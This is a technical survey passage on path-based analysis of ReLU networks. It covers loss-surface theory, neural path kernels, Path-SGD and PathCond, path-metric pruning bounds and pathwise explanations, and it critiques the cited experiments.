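Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wanted to explain why large networks trained from different random starts reach similar results, even though the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves). They wrote the output of a ReLU network without biases as a sum over paths and made five assumptions:

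1. Each path has its own input value, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.
2. Each path is active with the same probability ρ, independently of the input values.
3. The network is redundant, so a much smaller set of distinct weights would give almost the same accuracy.
4. These distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so every ordered product of them appears about equally often.
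5. The sum of the squared weights is constant.

Averaging over the random gates replaces each gate factor with ρ. For the two loss functions they studied, the loss then becomes, up to constants,

loss = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · (sum over i1, …, iH of X[i1, …, iH]·w[i1]·…·w[iH])

Here H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights, and each X is an independent random number. Λ is set to the H-th root of the number of paths. The example network has 8 paths and H = 3, so the model has Λ = 2 distinct weights in place of the network's ten.

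Physicists already knew this formula as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. The weights correspond to the spins, and the inputs set the strengths of their interactions. Choromanska and colleagues could therefore use existing theorems about its critical points, where the gradient is zero. When Λ is large, the local minima almost certainly lie in a band of loss values that starts at the global minimum. Critical points above the band are saddle points with many downward directions, which gradient descent should escape easily. Finding the global minimum takes exponentially long, but Choromanska and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter in practice because the global minimum often overfits.

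They also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, using widths from 25 to 500 units. Test loss varied less between runs in wider networks. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so a slightly lower training loss helped less as width grew. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the band of many similar minima appears only when H is at least 3. With one hidden layer, H is 2 and the model's loss is a quadratic form, which on a sphere has one pair of local minima, both global.

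### Why the assumptions fail

The first two assumptions are far from true in the example network. Its eight paths start from only two input values, so all the paths from x1 receive the same number. If the paths were active independently, there would be 2^8 = 256 possible sets of active paths. Only five occur, because paths through the same unit share its gate and the gates of the second layer depend on the first.

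Averaging over the gates also makes the output linear in the input. If we keep the true input values, the averaged output of the example is ρ·(−5·x1 − 4·x2) for every input. The actual network has five different slopes, so no value of ρ makes the two match.

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, state that the assumptions do not hold, and give the shared input values as an example. They still extend the model to networks with skip connections, whose paths have different lengths. If each gate is on with probability ρ, a path through r gates is active with probability ρ^r, which favours short paths. With a common choice of starting weights, the paths that dominate the loss have a length of about ρ/(1 + ρ) times the depth, or a third of the depth if ρ is 1/2.

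Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption that gates are random. If it held, every unit would be on for about the same share of inputs, and every input would switch on about the same share of units, though equal shares would not show that the gates are independent of each other. They tested a fully connected and a convolutional network, both untrained and trained on MNIST to at least 97 percent accuracy. The share of units switched on was nearly the same across inputs, except when the trained fully connected network received random noise. But the share of inputs that switched on a given unit varied widely between units, except in the untrained fully connected network on random noise. They concluded that realistic cases convincingly violate the assumption.

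Baskerville and colleagues also found almost the same band structure for activation functions other than the ReLU. The result is therefore not specific to the ReLU, but this also means the theory can't account for the activation function's effect on training, which can be large.

In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous said their own assumptions might be unrealistic and asked whether some could be dropped. Kawaguchi partly answered them in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) by proving, without such assumptions, that every local minimum of the squared loss is global in deep linear networks. These networks have no gates, though, and his corresponding result for non-linear networks still needs an independence assumption.

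### The neural path kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, kept the gates and asked what they contribute. Their neural path value is the path-lifting of a network without biases, and its inner product with the neural path feature, which lists the input values on the active paths, gives the output. In the example, with the paths in the same order as before, the features of two inputs are:

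```
(1, 2):  (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2)
(2, 1):  (0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1)
```

The neural path kernel is the inner product of the features of two inputs, here 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Only paths that are active for both inputs contribute, and each adds the product of the two input values where it starts. In a fully connected network, every input value feeds every unit of the first layer, so the same number of shared active paths starts at each input value. The number therefore comes out as a factor:

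neural path kernel of x and x′ = (inner product of x and x′) × (number of shared active paths per input value)

For the input (1, 2), only h2 and g2 are on, and for (2, 1), h1, h2 and g2 are on. The two inputs share one active path per input value, the one through h2 and g2. The inner product of the inputs is 4, so the kernel is 4·1 = 4.

We can count the shared paths without listing them by multiplying together the number of units in each layer that are on for both inputs. Two inputs can have active units in common without sharing a path. For example, g2 is on for both (1, 2) and (0, −1), but no first-layer unit is on for both, so the kernel is 0.

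### What the kernel says about training

When gradient descent reduces the error on one example, it also changes the outputs for others. For very small steps, the neural tangent kernel gives the size of this effect. It is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, taken with respect to the weights. In a network with fixed gates, the neural path kernel determines the tangent kernel's average value at the start of training.

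The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is a sum over the active paths through that weight. Each path contributes its input value times the product of its other weights. Multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ gives a sum over pairs of paths. Suppose the starting weights are independently +σ or −σ with equal probability, and that the gates don't depend on them. Two different paths then differ in at least one weight, whose random sign makes the pair's average contribution zero. A path paired with itself contributes σ^(2(d−1)) for each of its d weights, multiplied by the two input values. Therefore

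average tangent kernel = d·σ^(2(d−1))·(neural path kernel)

For (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the example, with d = 3 and σ = 1, the average is 3·4 = 12. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that as the width grows and σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√width, the kernel itself converges to this expression. Training a very wide network with fixed gates is then equivalent to a kernel method whose similarity measure depends only on the inputs and the gates.

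In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), one of the four referees objected that nobody trains ReLU networks this way. In an ordinary network, the gates and path weights are not independent, because the same weights determine both. Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out that in the usual theory of infinitely wide networks the gates barely change, so fixing them is a mild assumption there. But that theory leaves out gate learning, which their experiments try to measure.

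### Copying the gates and relearning the weights

To separate gates from weights, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks with the same architecture. The feature network only computes gates, and the value network uses them in place of its own. They compared four arrangements:

- **Random gates:** the feature network keeps its random starting weights, and only the value network trains.
- **Copied gates:** the feature network is a copy of a trained ReLU network, and the value network trains from random weights.
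- **Separately learned gates:** both networks train, with soft gates that can take any value between 0 and 1.
- **Ordinary ReLU network:** one set of weights determines both the gates and the path weights.

The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. The fully connected network classified MNIST images, and the convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 images. A "pooled" convolutional network averages each channel over the whole image before its last layers. The final column gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network that the copied gates closed.

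| Network and optimiser | Random gates | Copied gates | Separately learned gates | Ordinary ReLU | Gap closed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Convolutional, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Convolutional, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 | 86% |
| Pooled convolutional, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 | 97% |
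| Pooled convolutional, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 | 95% |

All the networks, including those with random gates, reached close to 100 percent accuracy on the training images. The gates therefore affected accuracy on new images but not whether the network could fit the training images. Starting the value network from the same random weights as the feature network, as in an ordinary ReLU network, changed the random-gate results by at most half a percentage point.

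In another experiment, they trained the pooled network for 60 epochs and copied its gates every 10 epochs. New weights trained with the gates from epoch 10 reached 72 percent accuracy, and accuracy rose with each later copy, to 79.43 percent at epoch 60. They cite 77.43 percent for a kernel method equivalent to an infinitely wide convolutional network, in which no gates are learned, and attribute finite networks' advantage over this method to gate learning. The 77.43 percent figure comes from earlier work by Arora and colleagues, so differences in architecture may account for part of the gap.

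### Do the gates hold almost all the information?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information in a trained network is stored in its gates. Their pooled networks fit this conclusion best. But in the unpooled convolutional network trained with SGD, copying the gates closed only about half the gap. Random gates also gave 67 percent accuracy in the pooled network, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten classes, so much of the performance doesn't need learned gates.

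The experiment also doesn't show that the original path weights held little information. The value network trained on the same labelled images as the original, so it could relearn from the labels whatever the old weights contained. The gates also depend on the weights, because finding the gates for a new image requires running the feature network with all the weights of the trained network. The results do support the claim that training produces gates that help new weights generalise, and that random gates are worse for this even when the training accuracy is the same.

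Another NeurIPS referee asked whether gate learning was just ordinary feature learning measured in a new way. Feature learning usually means that each hidden layer learns features that the next layer combines. The layers of a random-gate network also learn in this sense, since all the weights of its value network train, but the network still does worse. After reading the reply, the referee accepted that standard feature learning alone can't explain the difference between finite and infinitely wide networks. A third referee noted that the experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the first two reviews asked for a clearer account of earlier work. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had already separated gates from weights in 2019, in networks with one hidden layer, and found that ordinary ReLU networks were only marginally better than networks with random gates.

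How gradient descent learns gates is less clear. A gate's derivative is zero except where it flips, so the gradient doesn't directly show which gates to change. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error with the current gates, and some gates flip as a result. Lakshminarayanan and Singh used soft gates in the separate feature network because gradients can flow through them. With soft gates, the part of the tangent kernel from the gates was about as large on MNIST as the part from the path weights.

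### Where each path is active

We can also fix a path and look at the set of inputs for which it is active. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) calls this set the path's active region. In the example network, the path from x1 through h1 and g1 is active in the wedge between the rays through (−1, −1) and (2, −1), which consists of two linear regions. Each path is a linear model that applies only in its active region, and training can both change the model and move the region.

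In deep ReLU networks, the region of inputs where a path is active can be complicated. Yadav and colleagues construct a path that is active on two separate intervals, from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5. They also give a network in which a tiny change to one parameter shrinks a path's region from half the plane to a quarter.

They therefore designed a network that is easier to study, the deep linearly gated network. A separate network without ReLUs computes its gates, so each gate is on in a half-space of the input. A path is active in the intersection of its gates' half-spaces, one for each hidden layer. With five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, the gated network reached 73.2 percent test accuracy, compared with 72.2 percent for a ReLU network and 40.8 percent for a linear one. With larger ResNets, it was less accurate than the ReLU version, at 86 versus 91 percent with 34 layers and 89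 versus 94 percent with 110.

Yadav and colleagues trained both kinds of network on points on a circle. The target value varied slowly along one half of the circle and quickly along the other. Neither half was favoured at the start, but from the third epoch until the end of training, many more paths were active for points in the slowly varying half. Both networks reached a low loss in about 200 epochs, while a linearly gated network with its gates frozen at their random starting values took more than 2,000.

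In the linearly gated network, the cause can be seen in the units' half-spaces. Yadav and colleagues display four last-layer units, three of which had half-spaces that roughly matched the slowly varying half. They conjecture that gradient descent moves the active regions towards the simpler parts of a task, and they regard this as a weakness because the harder parts get fewer paths. When they scrambled the labels of half the classes in FashionMNIST, the images with unscrambled labels again had more active paths.

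For ReLU networks, the circle experiment shows that the number of active paths changes in this way, but not that half-spaces explain the change, because a ReLU network's later gates have bent borders. Yadav and colleagues rely on the two designs behaving similarly, which is less convincing for ResNets, where the accuracies differ by about five points. A larger number of active paths also doesn't by itself show how much the network has learned about a region, since the path weights can cancel.

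### Which gates win

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies why training arrives at some gates and not others. It treats a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways that compete to reduce the loss. Each pathway is a group of units, not a single path, and is active for some or all of the data. On a task in which items appear in several contexts, the paper shows that a pathway shared by all the data learns faster than one that uses only some of the input features or output labels. Once the shared pathway has finished learning, pathways active in two contexts learn the rest faster than those active in one. When all six candidate pathways of these two types train together, the single-context ones stay inactive.

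This gives a reason for particular gates to emerge, namely that they let the loss fall fastest. But the comparison between one and two contexts comes from simulation, and the reasoning depends on the structure of the task.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) instead describes the gates at the end of training. It proves that, under its assumptions, the incoming weights and biases of the hidden units line up along a limited number of directions, with an upper limit that depends on the training inputs. Units that point in the same direction have the same gate for every input, so they act together as one unit. A wide hidden layer can therefore have far fewer distinct gates than units after training.

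## Has thinking in paths improved training or pruning?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Rescaling a unit changes these derivatives but not the network's function, so two networks that compute the same function can train very differently. Researchers have tried to correct this with path weights, which rescaling doesn't change. They have also used path weights to decide which weights to remove from a trained network.

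### Why rescaled copies train differently

In the example network at the input (1, −1), h1 is 2, and g2 is on and feeds the output with weight −1. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from h1 to g2 is therefore 2·(−1) = −2. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves this weight from 1 to 1.02.

In the copy where h1 is rescaled by 10, the weight from h1 to g2 is 0.1, h1 is 20, and the derivative is −20, so the same learning rate moves the weight to 0.3. Undoing the rescaling turns 0.3 into 3. The weight has grown by 200 percent in this copy, compared with 2 percent in the unscaled one, and the two networks no longer compute the same function.

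The weights into h1 have the opposite problem and change too little. The weight from x1 to h1 moves from 1 to 0.99 in the original but only from 10 to 9.999 in the copy. Gradient descent takes smaller steps on the weights that rescaling enlarged and larger steps on those it shrank, whereas a method unaffected by rescaling would do the reverse.

This is a defect because training speed then depends on a choice that doesn't affect the function. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST, starting from ordinary random weights and from a randomly rescaled copy of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, did far worse when it started from the rescaled copy.

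### Path-SGD

Path-SGD, which Neyshabur and colleagues introduced in 2015, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the path weights. Ordinary gradient descent chooses the change in the weights that minimises

η·(gradient · change in weights) + ½·(squared size of the change in weights)

where η is the learning rate. Path-SGD replaces the last term with half the sum, over all paths, of the squared change in the path weight. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so Path-SGD works out the best step for each weight as if no other weight changed, then takes all these steps at once.

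If a single weight changes by Δ, the weight of every path through it changes by Δ times the product of the path's other weights. With g for the weight's gradient, the quantity to minimise is therefore

η·g·Δ + ½·γ·Δ², where γ = sum over paths through the weight of (product of the other weights)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = −η·g/γ. Path-SGD thus divides each weight's gradient by its own divisor γ. (There is also a version for other Lq path-norms, but the experiments used this one.)

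Two paths use the weight from h1 to g2. Their other weights are 1 and −1 on the path from x1, and −1 and −1 on the path from x2, so the divisor is 1 + 1 = 2. The step is 0.01·2/2 = 0.01, and the weight moves from 1 to 1.01. In the rescaled copy, the other weights are 10 and −1, and −10 and −1, so the divisor is 100 + 100 = 200. The step is 0.01·20/200 = 0.001, and the weight moves from 0.1 to 0.101, which is 1.01 after undoing the rescaling.

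The same holds for any unit and any positive factor c. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c divides the incoming weights' gradients by c and their divisors by c². Their steps are therefore multiplied by c, like the weights themselves. The outgoing weights' steps are likewise divided by c.

A forward and a backward run with squared weights give all the divisors without listing any paths. The forward run on an input of ones gives 2 at h1, and the backward run gives (−1)² = 1 at g2, so the divisor for the weight between them is 2·1 = 2. The two runs take about as long as processing one extra training example per batch.

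Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. AdaGrad adapts the step for each weight to that weight's past gradients. The networks again had two hidden layers of 4,000 units. For the unbalanced start, they picked 2,000 hidden units at random and rescaled each by a random factor. SGD and AdaGrad did so badly from this start that their error curves often didn't fit on the plots, while Path-SGD's curves were identical for the balanced and unbalanced starts.

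From a balanced initialisation, Path-SGD often reached the same training and test errors faster than SGD, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower. On CIFAR-100, SGD generalised slightly better when neither method used dropout. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST. Neyshabur and colleagues called these results a proof of concept and expected similar benefits for very deep convolutional networks, which they hadn't tested.

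### Batch normalisation and basis paths

Batch normalisation also controls the scale of units, but it uses data, dividing each unit's total input by its standard deviation over a batch. The squared L2 path-norm of the paths ending at a unit estimates the variance of that total without data, assuming the units feeding it are uncorrelated. In the example, this estimate is 7 for both g1 and g2. If x1 and x2 were independent with variance 1 and all gates stayed on, the true variances would be 5 and 9, because the totals would be −x1 − 2·x2 and 3·x1. Neyshabur and three colleagues developed this connection in *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2016), with a framework that includes both Path-SGD and batch normalisation.

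Gradient descent still depends on how the weights are scaled when a network uses batch normalisation. If we multiply the incoming weights of a normalised unit by 10, the function stays the same, but the gradient with respect to those weights shrinks by a factor of 10. The step is therefore 100 times smaller relative to the weights.

G-SGD, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes gradient steps on the weights of the basis paths, a small set of paths whose weights determine those of all the others. It then converts the result back into ordinary weights. The example network has ten weights and four hidden units, so G-SGD would train six path weights instead of ten ordinary weights.

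### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. We can treat it as a deep network in which many connections share a weight, so a single path can use one weight hundreds of times. The product of the weights along such a path can explode or vanish, which is one reason plain recurrent networks are hard to train.

*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) adapted Path-SGD to shared weights. The divisor for each shared weight is the sum of the divisors of the connections that share it, plus a term for paths that use the weight more than once. This extra term takes a lot of computation, but leaving it out made almost no difference in a language-modelling test. The simpler rule is still invariant under every rescaling that keeps the shared weights equal.

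One test of Path-SGD was the adding problem, in which a network reads a long list of numbers between 0 and 1 and must return the sum of two marked ones. With 750 numbers, a plain recurrent ReLU network with 100 hidden units trained by Path-SGD had an error of zero. The published result for an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network designed for long sequences, was a mean squared error of 0.167, the same as always answering 1. With 1,000 numbers, Path-SGD also failed. On MNIST digits read one pixel at a time, Path-SGD had a classification error of 3.1 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for SGD and a published 1.8 percent for an LSTM.

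For predicting the next character of a text, the table gives the test error in bits per character, so lower is better.

| Network | Penn Treebank | text8 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, Adam | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| ReLU network, Path-SGD gradients with Adam | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| LSTM, Adam | 1.41 | 1.52 |

Path normalisation closed more than half of the gap to the LSTM on both datasets. The reason is less clear, because Neyshabur and colleagues passed the divided gradients to Adam, which already divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Adam would cancel any divisor that stayed constant during training, so the gain must come from changes in the divisors or from smaller details of the set-up. Adam's steps also don't scale with the weights, so the combined method is no longer invariant under rescaling.

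### The path kernel

Path-SGD changes the training rule. A later approach keeps gradient descent and instead chooses which rescaled copy of the network to start from. Comparing the copies requires knowing how training changes the path weights.

As long as no gate flips on the training inputs and no weight changes sign, the loss L depends on the weights θ only through the path-lifting Φ, so we can write L(θ) = ℓ(Φ(θ)). Let J be the matrix with one row per path and one column per weight, whose entries are the derivatives of the path weights. An entry is the product of the path's other weights if the path uses the weight, and zero otherwise. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then gives

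```
change in θ = −∇L(θ) = −Jᵀ·∇ℓ(Φ)
change in Φ = J·(change in θ) = −J·Jᵀ·∇ℓ(Φ)
```

The matrix P = J·Jᵀ is the path kernel. If it were the identity matrix, the path weights would move as if we had run gradient descent on them directly. In practice, P speeds up some paths, slows others and couples paths that share weights.

The path x1 → h1 → g1 → y has weights 1, 1 and 2, so its diagonal entry in P is 2² + 2² + 1² = 9. In the rescaled copy, the weights are 10, 0.1 and 2, and the entry is 0.2² + 20² + 1² = 401.04. The path weight is 2 in both copies, but the same gradient would move it about 45 times as fast in the rescaled copy. The entry between this path and x2 → h1 → g1 → y is −5 in the original, so pushing one path's weight up pushes the other's down.

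The path kernel also appears in the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. For inputs x and x′, Lebeurrier and colleagues write this kernel, following earlier work, as

K(x, x′) = Z(x)·P·Z(x′)ᵀ

For a network without biases, Z(x) is the neural path feature. The data affect K only through Z, while P depends only on the weights. In the example, K at (1, −1) with itself is 55. The rescaling by 10 leaves Z unchanged but raises K to about 2,033, so a small gradient step changes the output about 37 times as much.

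If P were the identity, K would be the neural path kernel of the previous section. The formula given there for random starting weights follows because, with independent random signs, the off-diagonal entries of P average to zero and the diagonal entries are all equal, so P is on average a multiple of the identity.

### PathCond

PathCond (Lebeurrier and colleagues, 2026) rescales a network so that its path kernel is as close as possible to a multiple of the identity. Ordinary training then starts from the rescaled weights. Rescaling doesn't change the function the network computes, so it affects only how training proceeds.

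For ResNet-18, P would have more than 10^53 rows. Lebeurrier and colleagues therefore use G = Jᵀ·J, which has one row per weight and the same nonzero eigenvalues. They measure how far G is from the identity with a function of its determinant and diagonal entries. A rescaling changes the determinant by a known factor, so finding the best rescaling requires only the diagonal entries of G.

These diagonal entries are the Path-SGD divisors. PathCond in effect minimises the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, which is 1 when they are all equal. Path-SGD divides by them at every step, while PathCond makes them as equal as rescaling allows and then uses plain SGD.

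The divisors range from 2 to 20 in the example and from 0.05 to 800 in the rescaled copy, and the ratio rises from about 1.17 to about 17.9. PathCond goes through the hidden units one at a time and solves a quadratic equation to find each unit's best factor. For h1 in the rescaled copy, this factor is 0.1, which restores the original weights.

The derivation assumes that G has no zero eigenvalues, but rescaling any hidden unit changes the weights without changing the path-lifting, so G has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit. Lebeurrier and colleagues acknowledge that G generally has zero eigenvalues and use the formula anyway. The evidence for PathCond is therefore mainly experimental.

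PathCond, applied once at the start of training, let fully connected networks reach 99 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. The networks had hidden layers of 500 units and batch normalisation, and were trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. The speed-up was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. Equinormalisation, an earlier method that rescales at every step to keep the weights small, gave no speed-up. A convolutional network got close to its best training accuracy about 20 epochs earlier with PathCond and reached 80 percent test accuracy, compared with 77 percent for the other two methods.

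In theory, PathCond should help when layer widths are uneven or the starting weights are very small, because either condition spreads out the divisors. If all layers have the same width and the weights start at the usual scale, the divisors are already nearly equal and PathCond has little to correct. The networks above have 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 500 units and 10 outputs, but this unevenness matters less as more 500-unit layers are added. On MNIST autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, PathCond lowered the final training loss most for the networks whose layers narrowed most.

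Computing the rescaling takes 22 to 103 percent as long as one training epoch. Lebeurrier and colleagues stopped after ten passes over the units. For ResNet-18 and the convolutional network, this achieved only 20 to 30 percent of the possible improvement in the criterion, so more passes might help.

The speed-up shrinks as the learning rate grows. Both image experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times smaller than the 0.1 in the ResNet-18 pruning experiment below. Tuning the baseline's learning rate might recover some of the same gain. The training results also come from small networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and Lebeurrier and colleagues leave Adam and transformers to future work. They found that the rescaling still speeds up training with GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, although it preserves the network's function only approximately.

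### How far apart are two networks?

When we prune a network or round its weights so that they take fewer bits (quantisation), we want to know how much the output can change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* proves that, for parameters θ and θ′ of one architecture,

|output with θ − output with θ′| ≤ max(1, largest absolute input value) × (sum over all paths of |Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)|)

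If the network has several outputs, the left side is the sum of the changes in all of them. The bound holds for networks with pooling and skip connections. It requires that no weight have opposite signs in θ and θ′, and without this condition it fails for the earlier pair ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x).

The proof moves from θ to θ′ by changing each weight by a constant ratio per unit of time, so that a weight going from 1 to 4 passes through 2 halfway. For any one input, the gates flip finitely many times. Between two flips the output is linear in the path weights, so it changes by at most the input factor times their total change. Under these constant ratios each path weight only rises or only falls, so the total changes add up to the distance between the two path-liftings. The case where some weights are exactly zero follows by continuity.

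If no path weight grows in absolute value, the distance is the path-norm of θ minus that of θ′, so two forward passes are enough to compute it. This covers pruning and rounding towards zero, but not the usual rounding to the nearest value, for which the paper gives only an upper bound. The paper includes no quantisation experiments.

### Pruning by path weight

When we remove a single weight, the distance is the sum of the absolute path weights of all paths through it. The paper uses this sum as a score and prunes the weights with the lowest scores. Rescaling doesn't change the path weights, so it doesn't change the scores. Each score equals the weight times the derivative of the path-norm with respect to that weight, so one backward pass through the path-norm computation gives all the scores.

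The weight from h1 to g2 has the lowest score in the example, 1 + 1 = 2. Removing it lowers the path-norm from 15 to 13 and changes the output at (1, −1) from −1 to 1, the largest change the bound allows. Magnitude pruning, the standard method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In the original network, eight of the ten weights have magnitude 1, so it ranks them equally. In the rescaled copy, the two weights out of h1 are the smallest, at 0.1, so magnitude pruning removes both and cuts h1 off, even though one of them has a score of 4 and four other weights have scores of only 3.

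The paper compared the two methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After pruning, the surviving weights were reset and retrained as in the earlier ResNet-18 pruning experiment. A second version applied random rescalings by factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 before pruning. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The dense network reached 67.7%.

| Share of weights removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
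|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path score, with or without rescaling | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| Magnitude, no rescaling | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Magnitude, after random rescaling | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Without rescaling, magnitude pruning was more accurate than pruning by path score at every sparsity level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The paper treats the two methods as equally accurate, which is reasonable for differences this small, but it doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The path score has a clear advantage only when at least 40 percent of the weights are pruned after an artificial rescaling.

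At this scale, the bound is also too large to guarantee that removing a weight is harmless. Every path from an input uses exactly one of the 512,000 weights in the final layer of ResNet-18, so with a path-norm of about 10^30, the average score in that layer is about 10^24. The scores can still rank the weights, but they ignore interactions between pruned weights, which the most advanced pruning methods take into account. The paper presents its method as a proof of concept and suggests updating the scores after each removal.

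Path weights can also guide pruning before training. Lebeurrier and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Patil and Dovrolis that chooses which weights to keep by maximizing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the pruned network's path kernel. The method needs no training data because the path kernel depends only on the weights.

### What practice has adopted

None of these methods has become a standard tool. In 2026, eleven years after Path-SGD, Lebeurrier and colleagues still described using rescaling to improve training as an open problem. They compared PathCond with SGD and equinormalisation but not with Path-SGD.

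Path-based methods need little extra computation. Path-SGD adds about one example's work per batch, and computing all the pruning scores for ResNet-18 takes 32 milliseconds. A more likely obstacle to their wider use is that badly scaled networks are rare in practice. The standard ways of choosing starting weights keep the units balanced, and batch normalisation and Adam both control scale. The strongest results for Path-SGD and for the path score come from networks that researchers had deliberately unbalanced.

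The largest models also no longer use the architecture that the theory describes. Transformers commonly use GELU or gated activations, for which rescaling preserves the function only approximately or not at all, and the theorems on path distance exclude attention. Path-based training and pruning would have to be adapted to these networks before they could compete with the standard methods on them.

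## Can active paths explain a ReLU network's output on one input?

On any one input, the sum over active paths equals the network's output exactly. An exact list of contributions is attractive because many methods for explaining an output fit a simpler model to the network or average over altered inputs.

But for a large network, the list of active paths is far too long to read, even if only a tiny fraction of the paths is active. A path is also a chain of units, and a unit may not represent anything a person would recognise, such as an ear or a wheel.

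We can shorten the list by adding up the contributions of the active paths from each input. In the example network at (1, −1), this gives −5 for x1 and 4 for x2. For an image classifier, these sums, known as input × gradient, make a heat map with one number per pixel value. The heat map hides the cancellation between paths, so researchers have looked for explanations that are shorter than the full list but more detailed than the heat map.

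### Keeping only some of the units

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, explain an output with a subset of the hidden units. They call any connected set of hidden units a path, even if it has several units in one layer. We call this a "unit set" here, because it can contain many paths in the sense used so far. Each unit set that has units in every hidden layer has a linear piece, the sum of all the paths that run only through its units. The piece counts only when every unit in the set is on.

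| Unit set | Linear piece | Linear regions where it counts | Value at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, g1 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | 2 | 4 |
| h2, g1 | −4·x1 − 2·x2 | 1 | −2 |
| h1, g2 | −x1 + x2 | 3 | −2 |
| h2, g2 | −2·x1 − x2 | 3 | −1 |
| h1, h2, g2 | −3·x1 | 2 | −3 |
| All four | −5·x1 − 4·x2 | 1 | −1 |

Adding a unit to a set can only shrink the range of inputs where its piece counts. With all the active units, the piece is the ordinary slope of the region. Lim and colleagues prove that each piece is a sum of terms from the path sum. Which piece best explains an output is a separate question, and they answer it with a selection rule:

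1. Start at the last hidden layer. Multiply each unit's value by its weight into each class score, and turn these products into shares that add up to 1 across the classes.
2. Keep the units with the largest shares for the class of interest, up to a maximum number called the width. Drop any unit whose share is below one over the number of classes.
3. Move down a layer and repeat, counting only the connections into units already kept.
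4. Stop after a chosen number of layers, called the depth, and use all the active units in the layers below.

In the example, the output can serve as the score for "yes" and its negative as the score for "no". At (1, −1), g1 adds 2 to the output and g2 subtracts 3, so the rule keeps g1 for "yes". Through g1, h1 adds 4 and h2 subtracts 2, so it keeps h1. The explanation for "yes" is the piece 2·x1 − 2·x2, which is worth 4. For "no" with a width of 2, the rule keeps g2, h1 and h2, and the resulting piece is worth −3. The two pieces add up to 1, while the output is −1, because neither includes the paths through h2 and g1.

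Lim and colleagues regard leaving units out as an advantage because the remaining units all support the same answer. They illustrate this with a small network whose output at (1, 4) is 3. One first-layer unit raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 1, and the rule keeps only the first. The slope is (−2, 0) with both units and (−1, 1) with the first alone. Raising x2 from 4 to 5 leaves the output at 3, so x2 has no effect there, but the slope with the first unit alone gives x2 a contribution of 4. The explanation is more consistent because it omits the unit that cancels this contribution.

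### Tests on images

Lim and colleagues tested the resulting heat maps with two measures. Insertion adds pixels to an image in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's performance rises, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a lower score is better. The table compares the unit sets with the input × gradient map, which uses all the active units, and with the best of five other methods.

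| Network and images | Measure | Unit sets | All active units | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| | Deletion | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.762 |
| | Deletion | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 |
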